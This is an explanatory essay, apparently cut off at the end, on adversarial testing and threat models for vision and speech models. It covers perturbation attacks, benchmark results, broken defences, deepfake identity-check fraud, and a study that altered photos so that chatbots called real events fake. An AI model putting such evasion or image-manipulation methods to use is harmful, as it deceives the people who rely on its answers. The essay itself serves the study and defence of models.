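# Testing image, video and audio models against realistic adversaries

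## What do an adversarial test and a threat model consist of?

Adversarial testing measures how well a machine-learning model works when somebody is trying to make it fail. The models concerned recognise things in images, video and sound, for example to count people, transcribe speech or pick out vehicles in drone footage. An ordinary test counts a model's mistakes on a sample of typical inputs, while an adversarial test uses inputs that an attacker, or a researcher standing in for one, has built to cause mistakes. The results are often far worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that even where a model outperforms people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

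Researchers disagree about how much power a test should give the attacker. Most published tests give the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over every pixel or audio sample. Few real attackers have either, so some researchers would rather design tests around a specific attacker in a specific setting.

An adversarial example is the input that the attacker builds. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition depends on who supplied the picture or recording and why, not on its other properties. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for an input that the model handled correctly until someone made a small change to it. That usage goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image's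 pixels could make a neural network mislabel it. The broader idea is older, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to studies of spam filters in 2004 and to a paper from 1988.

NIST also sorts attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before the model is deployed. In an evasion attack, the model is already deployed, and the attacker can change only its inputs. Adversarial examples fall under evasion. Poisoning needs different tests, which examine where the data and the model came from.

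### The standard test

The usual test grew up around image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. The tester takes a picture that the model labels correctly, sets a limit on how far the picture may change, and searches within that limit for the change that most increases the model's error. If the label flips, the attack has succeeded. The tester repeats this over a whole test set and reports the share of pictures that the model still gets right, known as robust accuracy. As a formula, the search is:

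maximise L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and y is its correct label. The change d is a list of the same length that the tester adds to x. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model favours the correct label less. The norm ‖d‖ is a single number for the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. The most common choice, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any one value, so the tester may alter every pixel but may not change any colour value by more than ε. A change within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

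In this version, the tester looks for any error. To cause a specific error, such as a stop sign being read as a speed limit, the tester replaces y with the desired label and minimises the loss, as *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes.

For a large network nobody can solve the problem exactly, so testers approximate. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for using projected gradient descent. At each step, the software calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and changes the value slightly in that direction. It then moves any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats these steps until the loss levels off. When Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures,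 the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence that the method misses little, although they acknowledged that isolated, much worse cases could exist.

A failed search does not prove that a picture is safe, since a better search might have broken it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard meant to bring this bound closer to the true figure. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Three use full knowledge of the model, while the fourth only sends it inputs and observes its outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255, which means that an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the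 range.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's scores. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6% of untouched pictures right and 75.28% under attack. All 98 models on that track were trained to resist attack, and they averaged 53.44% under attack. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of untouched pictures right, so the most robust one gives up about six points of accuracy on those pictures.

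### Other models, other scores

Accuracy suits a classifier because a classifier gives one answer per input. Many cameras and microphones feed other kinds of models. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A tracker links those boxes from one video frame to the next, so that each person or vehicle keeps a single identity. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (Henrich, Post and colleagues, 2025) tests both on pigs in barns, where they pile up and hide one another and dirt gets on the lens. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, and a speaker identifier works out whose voice is in a recording.

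Testers usually score detectors by mean average precision. The calculation, described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), starts by matching the detector's boxes to the correct ones. Two boxes match if their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is large enough. For each type of object, the tester ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident and works down the list, calculating precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. The average precision for that type is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and the final score is the mean over all types.

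Suppose a picture shows four people and the detector draws three boxes. In order of confidence, the first is right, the second is wrong and the third is right. As each box is counted, precision goes from 100% to 50% to 67%, and recall goes from 25% to 25% to 50%. Testers smooth the precision-recall curve by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or beyond, which here gives an average precision of about 0.42. A widely used version, which *HybriDLA* (2025) follows, repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests printed-style patterns against person detectors. Only one type of object matters there, so the mean across object types is the average precision for people.

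The usual score for a speech recogniser is word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. In an example from *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the speaker says "please open the windows" and the recogniser writes "open a window". One of the four words is missing and two are wrong, so the rate is 75%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) points out that the rate passes 100% when extra words outnumber correct ones.

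Speech recognisers make many errors without any attacker. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a test on recordings from body-worn cameras produced 84 wrong, 46 missing and 27 extra words against a 484-word transcript, a word error rate of 32.44%. An adversarial test needs that baseline, or errors caused by wind and crosstalk will be attributed to the attacker. The error rate also depends on which transcript is treated as correct. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems on people reading from a script. Google's Gemini had 3.7% extra words measured against the script, but only 1.6% measured against what the readers said, because they repeated and corrected themselves.

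Neither score takes account of which errors matter. Word error rate gives a recogniser the same penalty for transcribing "Patrick" as "Patricia" or as "playing", as *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) observes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which deals with self-driving cars, argues that mean average precision exaggerates the effect of attacks, because it also drops when an attack only disturbs boxes that have no bearing on safety. The alternative is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is met, which requires the tester to define that goal first.

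### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and constraints. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a model is robust is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. The standard test also has a threat model, though much of it is implicit in the formula. The attacker wants to cause any error, knows everything about the model and can change every pixel by up to ε. The attacker alters the model's input directly, and the only limit on time is the computing budget.

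A more everyday example is a camera over a shop door that counts people as they enter and leave. Staff lock up once the two counts match. A thief wants to get in uncounted and hide until the staff have gone.

The thief needs the camera to make a particular error at a particular moment. It could either miss one person coming in or count an exit that never happened. Mistaking a coat stand for a customer coming in would hurt the thief, because entries and exits would no longer match and staff will go and look. A test that treats every miscount as a success for the attacker would therefore misrepresent this thief's goal.

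Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. White-box attackers know it completely, while black-box attackers know little or nothing about its insides but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. NIST puts a range of grey-box cases between them, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not the numbers it learned in training. The thief might read the maker's name off the camera, buy another one and rehearse at home. If its software differs from the shop's, this is a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the attack on a substitute and hopes it also works on the target. Practice visits to the shop would reveal almost nothing, because the thief cannot see the shop's count. A test should base its assumptions about attackers' knowledge on evidence of what real attackers tend to know.

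An attacker's abilities are what the attacker can control. NIST lists six, including control over the training data, the model's source code and the inputs the model receives in use. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker chooses the starting input and how far it may then change. They describe five degrees of freedom, from changes nobody could notice to no constraint at all. The thief has to start with a human body that must pass through the door. The thief can choose clothes, an umbrella, a large box and the time of the visit, and no ε limits these choices. The thief can't control the lighting or the other customers, and can't do anything odd enough to make a shop assistant look up.

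A threat model also covers the attacker's time and resources. *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attack methods from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a stage at which attackers build, buy or steal what they need, such as data, computing infrastructure and accounts. The thief might have a few hundred pounds, a spare camera and two or three visits before their face becomes familiar. The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who sees the attack first can train a new model against it, so a trick that works in one burglary may not work in the next.

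### Where the attacker gets in

The remaining part is the point of entry, which the tester has to find by following the signal. Light from the doorway passes through the lens to the camera's sensor. The camera compresses the video, discarding detail that a viewer would hardly notice, and sends it across the shop's network to a computer. There a detector finds the people in each frame, a tracker links them over time, and a simple program changes the count when someone crosses a line on the floor. The manager reads the result on a screen. Sound takes a similar route from a room to a microphone, through compression to a recogniser, and then to whoever reads the transcript.

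An attacker can intervene at any stage. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises and decoys, which work at the scene, and laser pointers and light bulbs, which work against the sensor. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) describes other methods, including ultrasound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser until the picture blurs. An intruder on the network could swap or edit the video before or after compression. Someone who can give files directly to the model, as people do when they upload a photograph to a website, bypasses the camera. An accomplice might also wear down the manager with false counts until nobody trusts the number.

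Attacks fall into two broad families. A physical attack changes the scene or the sound before the sensor records it, for example by wearing a printed pattern past the camera or playing a doctored recording through a loudspeaker. A digital attack changes the data afterwards, for example by editing the video or audio file. The standard test is digital, but *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that it is hard to control a model's input in the real world, although physical attacks build on digital methods.

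The thief's attack is physical and changes the scene that the camera records. An employee with the password to the video system could try a digital attack, but could also just type in a different count. According to Gilmer and colleagues, when an attacker has an easier option like this, researchers who focus on adversarial examples may be missing something important about the system's security.

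## What do idealised attacks leave out, and what are they good for?

Gilmer and colleagues believed that most research on defences had the same gap. They surveyed papers that proposed ways to protect models, and many of these papers warned of a serious security threat. Well over fifty of them followed the rules of the standard test, in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen input. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no work that had used these rules to secure a real system, and they concluded that most of the papers studied toy games with no link to any specific security concern.

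### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic example of each of their five degrees of freedom.

In the loosest case, the attacker can use any input. For example, someone trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody else is watching.

A content-constrained input can take any form as long as it serves the attacker's purpose. For example, a spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so it makes little sense to model them as picking a random email and altering it slightly.

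A non-suspicious input can also be anything that seems ordinary to whoever is around. For example, an attacker could hide a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that the device unlocks the house or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example assumes someone is in the room to become suspicious and that the device obeys without answering aloud. If the device announced the purchase, it would reveal the attack anyway, and the attacker would have little reason to make the recording sound ordinary.

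An attacker making a content-preserving change has to start from a particular input and keep its substance. Suppose someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The fight must stay watchable, but it doesn't have to look untouched. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a tighter crop, a wide border or footage filmed off a television screen. Pirates already make such changes, none of which would fit within the usual limit on perturbation size, ε.

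The strictest constraint on an attacker is that a person can't tell the altered input from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to meet this constraint, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps attackers, who may go unnoticed for longer or find it easier to deny the attack, but those who can't make an invisible change will normally settle for a visible one.

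The standard test fits this last category best, but still poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks almost the same to a viewer, but it alters so many pixel values that the change is large by the usual norms. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original by such a norm, yet look altered to very different degrees.

### The knocked-over stop sign

Defence papers often motivated their work with the example of a stop sign carrying a subtle pattern that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers must deal with missing signs even if nobody attacks.

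An attacker might still use a pattern rather than knock the sign down, because a fallen sign is conspicuous. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Most defences make it easier because they make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Across four versions of the standard test, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

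Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about what follows from this. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it, so designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy on adversarial ones by how often they expect an attack. In one comparison he cited, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. A shop with thousands of customers and one thief a month is far below that figure, although failing to count the thief may cost it far more than miscounting a customer.

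Gilmer and colleagues also tested their argument on a respected defence, a model by Mądry and colleagues that reads handwritten digits and that nobody had broken under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the model after a median of six tries, and this required no knowledge of the model. The defence worked as its designers had promised, but it gave little protection against an attacker who only had to keep the digit legible.

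### A case where subtlety matters

A more convincing use for small changes appeared in 2026. People now ask chatbots whether pictures are genuine, and others read the answers on social media. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs so that a model would respond as if it had received a different picture. Readers see a normal photograph with a confident answer about it, and they would have a reason to doubt that answer if the photograph looked tampered with.

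The researchers used projected gradient descent, mostly with the usual limit of 8/255. They had no access to the commercial chatbots' internals, so they developed the changes on public image models and relied on them transferring to the chatbots. One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, altered to resemble the phrase "fake news" in the public models' internal representation. They asked each of six chatbots about each photograph five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them.

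This comes close to the example that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find. Direct control of the pixels seems far-fetched for a camera over a shop door, but it is realistic when anybody can upload a file. The attack still only loosely matches the standard rules. Readers don't have the original photograph beside the altered one, so the altered one only has to look ordinary. The attacker can also choose which photograph to use and try several versions first, and the researchers had to raise the limit to 32/255 for pictures with prominent text. None of this shows that such small changes would work when photographed by a camera.

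### Why testers still use the strongest attack

The main argument against replacing the standard threat model, unrealistic as it is, with a few plausible tricks is the history of broken defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that other researchers later broke. Their designers had usually tested them against attacks that were too weak.

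Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen recently published defences and broke them all. One combined several networks, trained to differ from one another so that a single change would be less likely to fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same limit on changes and simply searched harder:

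| Change to the search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different search method added | 5% |
| A few repeats on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The attacker in the last row has no more control over the picture than the attacker in the first, so the 48% figure reflected how long the designers kept trying more than how robust the model was.

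Another of the thirteen defences protected speech recognisers. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. A mismatch suggested an attack, because a doctored recording often produced the attacker's text only when transcribed whole. The designers' own attacks on the defence sometimes failed, even with no limit on the noise they could add. That made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, since an attacker with unlimited noise can drown out the recording. They built an attack that made the two transcripts agree, and it fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The defence raised the typical size of the change needed only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

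Both are examples of an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an influential 2018 paper on broken defences, defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. A defence has to survive such attacks because real attackers can also study it and adjust. Carlini and colleagues add that designers should not rely on keeping a method secret, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defence may depend on a small secret, like a password, but only if its owner can easily replace the secret and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

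Adaptive testing takes skilled labour. Nearly all of the thirteen teams had tried some form of it, often by reusing an attack that had broken another defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten every defence, and concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

### What a fixed limit offers

An ε limit also has an advantage over a list of known tricks, such as stickers, hats and disguises, because it covers every change within the limit, including changes nobody has thought of yet. But only a mathematical proof can establish for certain that no attack within the limit works.

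Such proofs exist. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard provably withstands every permitted change on 32.24% of the test pictures. The leaderboard's attacks left it with 32.64% accuracy, so its true accuracy under the permitted changes lies between those two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues also point out that such a proof covers only the pictures that were checked, not new ones.

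Worst-case searches can be useful even where there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search has a better chance, and if a powerful search finds nothing, the system is unlikely to fail by chance.

Fixed rules also make results comparable. On RobustBench, a 2018 model by Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04% of its answers right under attack, and the leading model, from 2024, gets 73.71%. Both faced the same pictures and the same attack limit, so the gain is real progress on this particular test. Four other published defences score below 2%. MeanSparse fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack better suited to its design and now ranks second.

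To keep the automatic test reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of model, including those that behave randomly, because randomness often makes standard attacks fail without making a model much safer. The leaderboard is therefore no use to someone whose system does use randomness. The attacks also need checking, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that researchers often do this poorly. It presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack software by how well it finds a model's worst errors.

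### Is the small-change problem still worth studying?

Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that limits based on a norm do not match real threats very well. They defended these limits as a useful exercise, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

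For some systems, passing the standard test isn't necessary for resisting realistic attackers. Failing it implies a real weakness if the realistic attacker can make the small changes used in the test, as someone who uploads a file can. The shop thief can't set the value of individual pixels, so a camera could do terribly in the test and still count every thief who walked past it in a patterned coat.

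Researchers also disagree about whether progress against small changes carries over to other attacks. The original hope was that solutions to this toy problem would generalise, but Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best ones seemed not to. Croce and colleagues cite several studies in which training against small changes helped with unfamiliar changes. Schwinn and colleagues report that models that resisted small changes could still fail because of altered colours, weather or adversarial patches.

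The problem itself remains largely unsolved, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the earlier defences. *Position* argues that researchers should keep working on narrow problems of this sort, because a field that can't solve a carefully defined problem is unlikely to solve a vague one. It also argues that each paper should state whether it investigates a real security weakness or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it accordingly. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something similar seven years earlier.

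Schwinn and colleagues also favour simple, measurable problems, but they take seriously the opposing case that real attackers face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model, and that progress on a simplified task can create a false sense of security. Both papers are chiefly about language models and use image classifiers as a precedent. Zhang and colleagues, whose team again includes Tramèr, claim more directly that resistance to altered images is now a practical safety problem. Their evidence is strong for chatbots that accept uploads but applies much less to cameras and microphones.

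### Two different mistakes

A test can assume the wrong attacker, or it can use attacks weaker than the assumed attacker could mount. These mistakes need different remedies, but people in the debate often treat them as one.

Suppose one tester of the shop camera assumes the thief can edit every pixel by up to ε. This assumption is too generous, because a real thief can't edit pixels. It is also too strict, because a real thief can carry a large box, which changes the picture by far more than ε. The result could therefore make the camera look worse or better than it is, and a longer search for attacks won't make the test more relevant.

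Another tester correctly limits the thief to clothes, umbrellas and boxes, but tries only three shirt patterns, all borrowed from an old paper. The camera counts all three wearers, and the tester declares it safe. This test uses a weak attack, even though its assumptions about the attacker are realistic. The mistake can only make the camera look safer than it is, and the remedy is to search harder for a better shirt, umbrella or box.

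Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a defence for security reasons should model a realistic attacker and then test the defence with the strongest attack available to that attacker. A tester might use full knowledge of the camera's software to find the most effective umbrella, even if no thief would have that knowledge. If that umbrella fails, thieves who know less should fail too, but if it works, the tester still has to ask whether a thief could have found it. Gilmer and colleagues warn that assuming the attacker knows too much can make a test too pessimistic. For example, a website that bans people after their first forbidden upload gives them no chance to practise.

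A successful idealised attack proves that a damaging input exists, but doesn't show that a thief could get it to the model through a shop's camera. When a strong idealised attack fails, that is good evidence that the model resists small digital changes, but it isn't evidence about physical tricks such as hiding behind an umbrella. A successful attack in a realistic scenario shows that the kind of thief simulated can beat the camera under the test conditions. If the realistic attack fails, the result covers only the methods the tester tried, and a thief with a better idea may still succeed.

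Some of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend for idealised attacks would also help with realistic ones. Giving the attacker more freedom should never lower the success rate, and with enough freedom it should reach 100%. Someone testing the shop camera could include a thief who is allowed to put a bag over the lens. If the results show the camera still counting that thief, the test contains a mistake.

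## Which attackers should a test assume?

Security staff at technology companies often say that real attackers simply guess. Several said so at a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, where academics were surprised at how little their work on attacks worried the people running real systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence. The gradients in the title are what an attacker using projected gradient descent calculates to find out which way to change each pixel.

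Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from gradients or from adversarial examples of the kind researchers build. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

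This sample can't settle the question because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A carefully optimised page would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no expert would review it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same pages as having evaded the detector, although Apruzzese and colleagues report that the pages went to experts for review.

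In a 2021 contest, teams of skilled attackers had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries (trial submissions) as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the attack with the fewest queries may have taken the most time. Researchers seldom count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none included the attacker's labour.

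Simple tricks still work on a large scale. In 2026 the security company Barracuda found over a million phishing emails that used hidden, harmless text to get past filters, including AI-based ones (OECD, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, 2026).

### Fake faces in identity checks

For video, the clearest recent cases come from remote identity checks, in which a bank or shopping app asks the user to look into a phone's camera and nod, blink or turn their head. Software checks whether the face matches the right person and runs a liveness check, which tests whether somebody is really there.

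In November 2026, China National Radio covered a Hangzhou court case. 马, 于 and 王 (2026) report in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* that two people collected photographs, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social network and turned the photographs into videos of nodding, blinking faces. An app on their phone replaced the real camera with a virtual one, so a shopping platform received the fake video instead of a live picture. They broke into accounts and sold the owners' delivery addresses and shopping-basket contents. They also passed identity checks for paying customers.

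Three months earlier, Spanish police had arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to pose as 30 different people in live video checks. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain use for legally recognised signatures. Police say he used face-swapping software, altered photographs and a lighting rig that imitated the security features of identity documents. The scheme failed when the software glitched and the camera briefly showed his own face.

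These videos are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but neither report describes anyone calculating small pixel changes to fool the checking software. The Hangzhou pair did train a model, but its purpose was to swap faces.

Remote identity checks, like chatbot uploads, give attackers direct control of the digital input, because the attacker owns the phone and can replace the picture before it reaches the app. Testers should therefore establish who owns the sensor before deciding whether to include digital attacks.

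Testing laboratories already treat the two routes separately. Haider explains in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that one standard covers masks, printed photographs and screens held up to a real camera, while another covers video that bypasses the camera. A product that passes one test may still fail the other. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the distinction matches what happened in Hangzhou.

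Attackers can also buy tools that make up for skills they lack. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes Jinkusu Cam, a live-video face-swapping tool that its maker aims at the identity checks of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. An attack that needs a specialist today may be sold as a product next year, so a test shouldn't assume that attackers are limited to their own skills.

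### Boxes and tyres

Two well-known military stories also involve simple disguises, but the evidence for them is weaker than their fame suggests.

The first comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells how US Marines got past a system that the military research agency DARPA had developed to detect people. According to Business Insider, the Marines had spent six days helping to train the system. Eight of them then tried to touch a robot in the middle of a traffic circle without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two crossed under a cardboard box, giggling, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which attributes the story to a source called Phil. DARPA (2019) confirms that it held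 field tests with Marines in California, in a programme managed by Lt. Col. Phil Root, who may well be the Phil in the book. That makes the story plausible, but it is still one person's account of a game at the end of a training course.

The second story is about Russian bombers. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show car tyres on their wings at Engels air base. The tyres' purpose is less certain, and Russia has never given a reason, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered them as an example of how to confuse weapons that match images. She said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

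Others have suggested that the tyres protect the aircraft against blasts, but The War Zone finds this less convincing in *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. Oleniak, in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, reports that the tyres may matter more for the aircraft's heat signature than for its appearance. A missile that compares its view with a stored reference picture may not use machine learning. Moore's remark also doesn't show that tyres ever saved a bomber.

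Both stories give testers useful ideas, since trying a box or a few tyres costs almost nothing, but they are little evidence of how often such tricks work.

### Do these attacks call for a more robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations can protect themselves better by means other than robust machine learning. They studied eight cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. In one, criminals animated stolen photographs to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and used the stolen identities to claim $77 million on invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, registration in person and a cryptographic key, rather than a face recogniser that is harder to fool.

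They thought a more robust model could have helped in only two of the eight cases. One involved an antivirus program that anybody could buy and take apart. Researchers got malware past it by adding pieces of text from the program's list of trusted software. The other involved a face-recognition service that had left its code and training data exposed on a badly configured server.

Eight cases are weak evidence for a general claim. Several were academic demonstrations with no criminal involved, and Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, all of which face more determined attackers.

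The stronger part of their argument is a calculation, which gives a formula for the trade-off that Goodfellow described. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Suppose every attack beats the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if:

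z < A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. On average, the robust image classifiers in Bunzel's comparison fell well short of that. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

However, Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors are rarely all equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning justifies using the robust model even if it is almost 48 points less accurate. Organizations that would suffer different losses from an attack, such as a bank and a corner shop, could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same model.

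### What a lack of reports can prove

The absence of known gradient-based attacks on cameras is informative only if such attacks would probably have been discovered and reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database consists of reports submitted by journalists, users and researchers. For an attack using small pixel changes to appear there, somebody would have to notice the error, realise it was deliberate, work out the method and decide to report it.

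Suppose 1% of successful attacks were reported. After 100 attacks, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports, and it would take about 300 attacks for that chance to fall to 5%. If half were reported, a lack of reports would be surprising after just five attacks. Nobody knows the true figure, but attackers who get caught are unlikely to be typical. In the Spanish case, a glitch exposed the suspect, and someone with better software might still be operating undetected.

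Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limit. They call the task a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to supply, and say only that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers use gradients. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) maintains that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise.

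There is firmer evidence that simple attacks work against systems in use, and a criminal who can succeed with a face-swapping app has little reason to develop anything more sophisticated. Every realistic test should therefore include simple attacks. This doesn't justify leaving out sophisticated ones, especially where the likely attacker is a foreign army with plenty of money and strong reasons to keep its methods secret.

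### What outsiders can find out

A test also has to assume how much the attacker knows. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box attacks, meaning an outsider could both inspect the model and send it inputs. The figure for black-box attacks was 34.6%.

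They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Respondents whose system allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
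| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume too many queries and should aim for fewer than 100. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 800 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, and about 24% of respondents had such a system.

The respondents worked on many kinds of AI, and they could describe only the ways into their systems that they knew about. With a camera-based system, passers-by can supply inputs without seeing outputs. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents described this combination. An attacker in that position needs attacks developed on another model to transfer to the target, and Grosse and colleagues want more research on this.

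### What knowledge is worth

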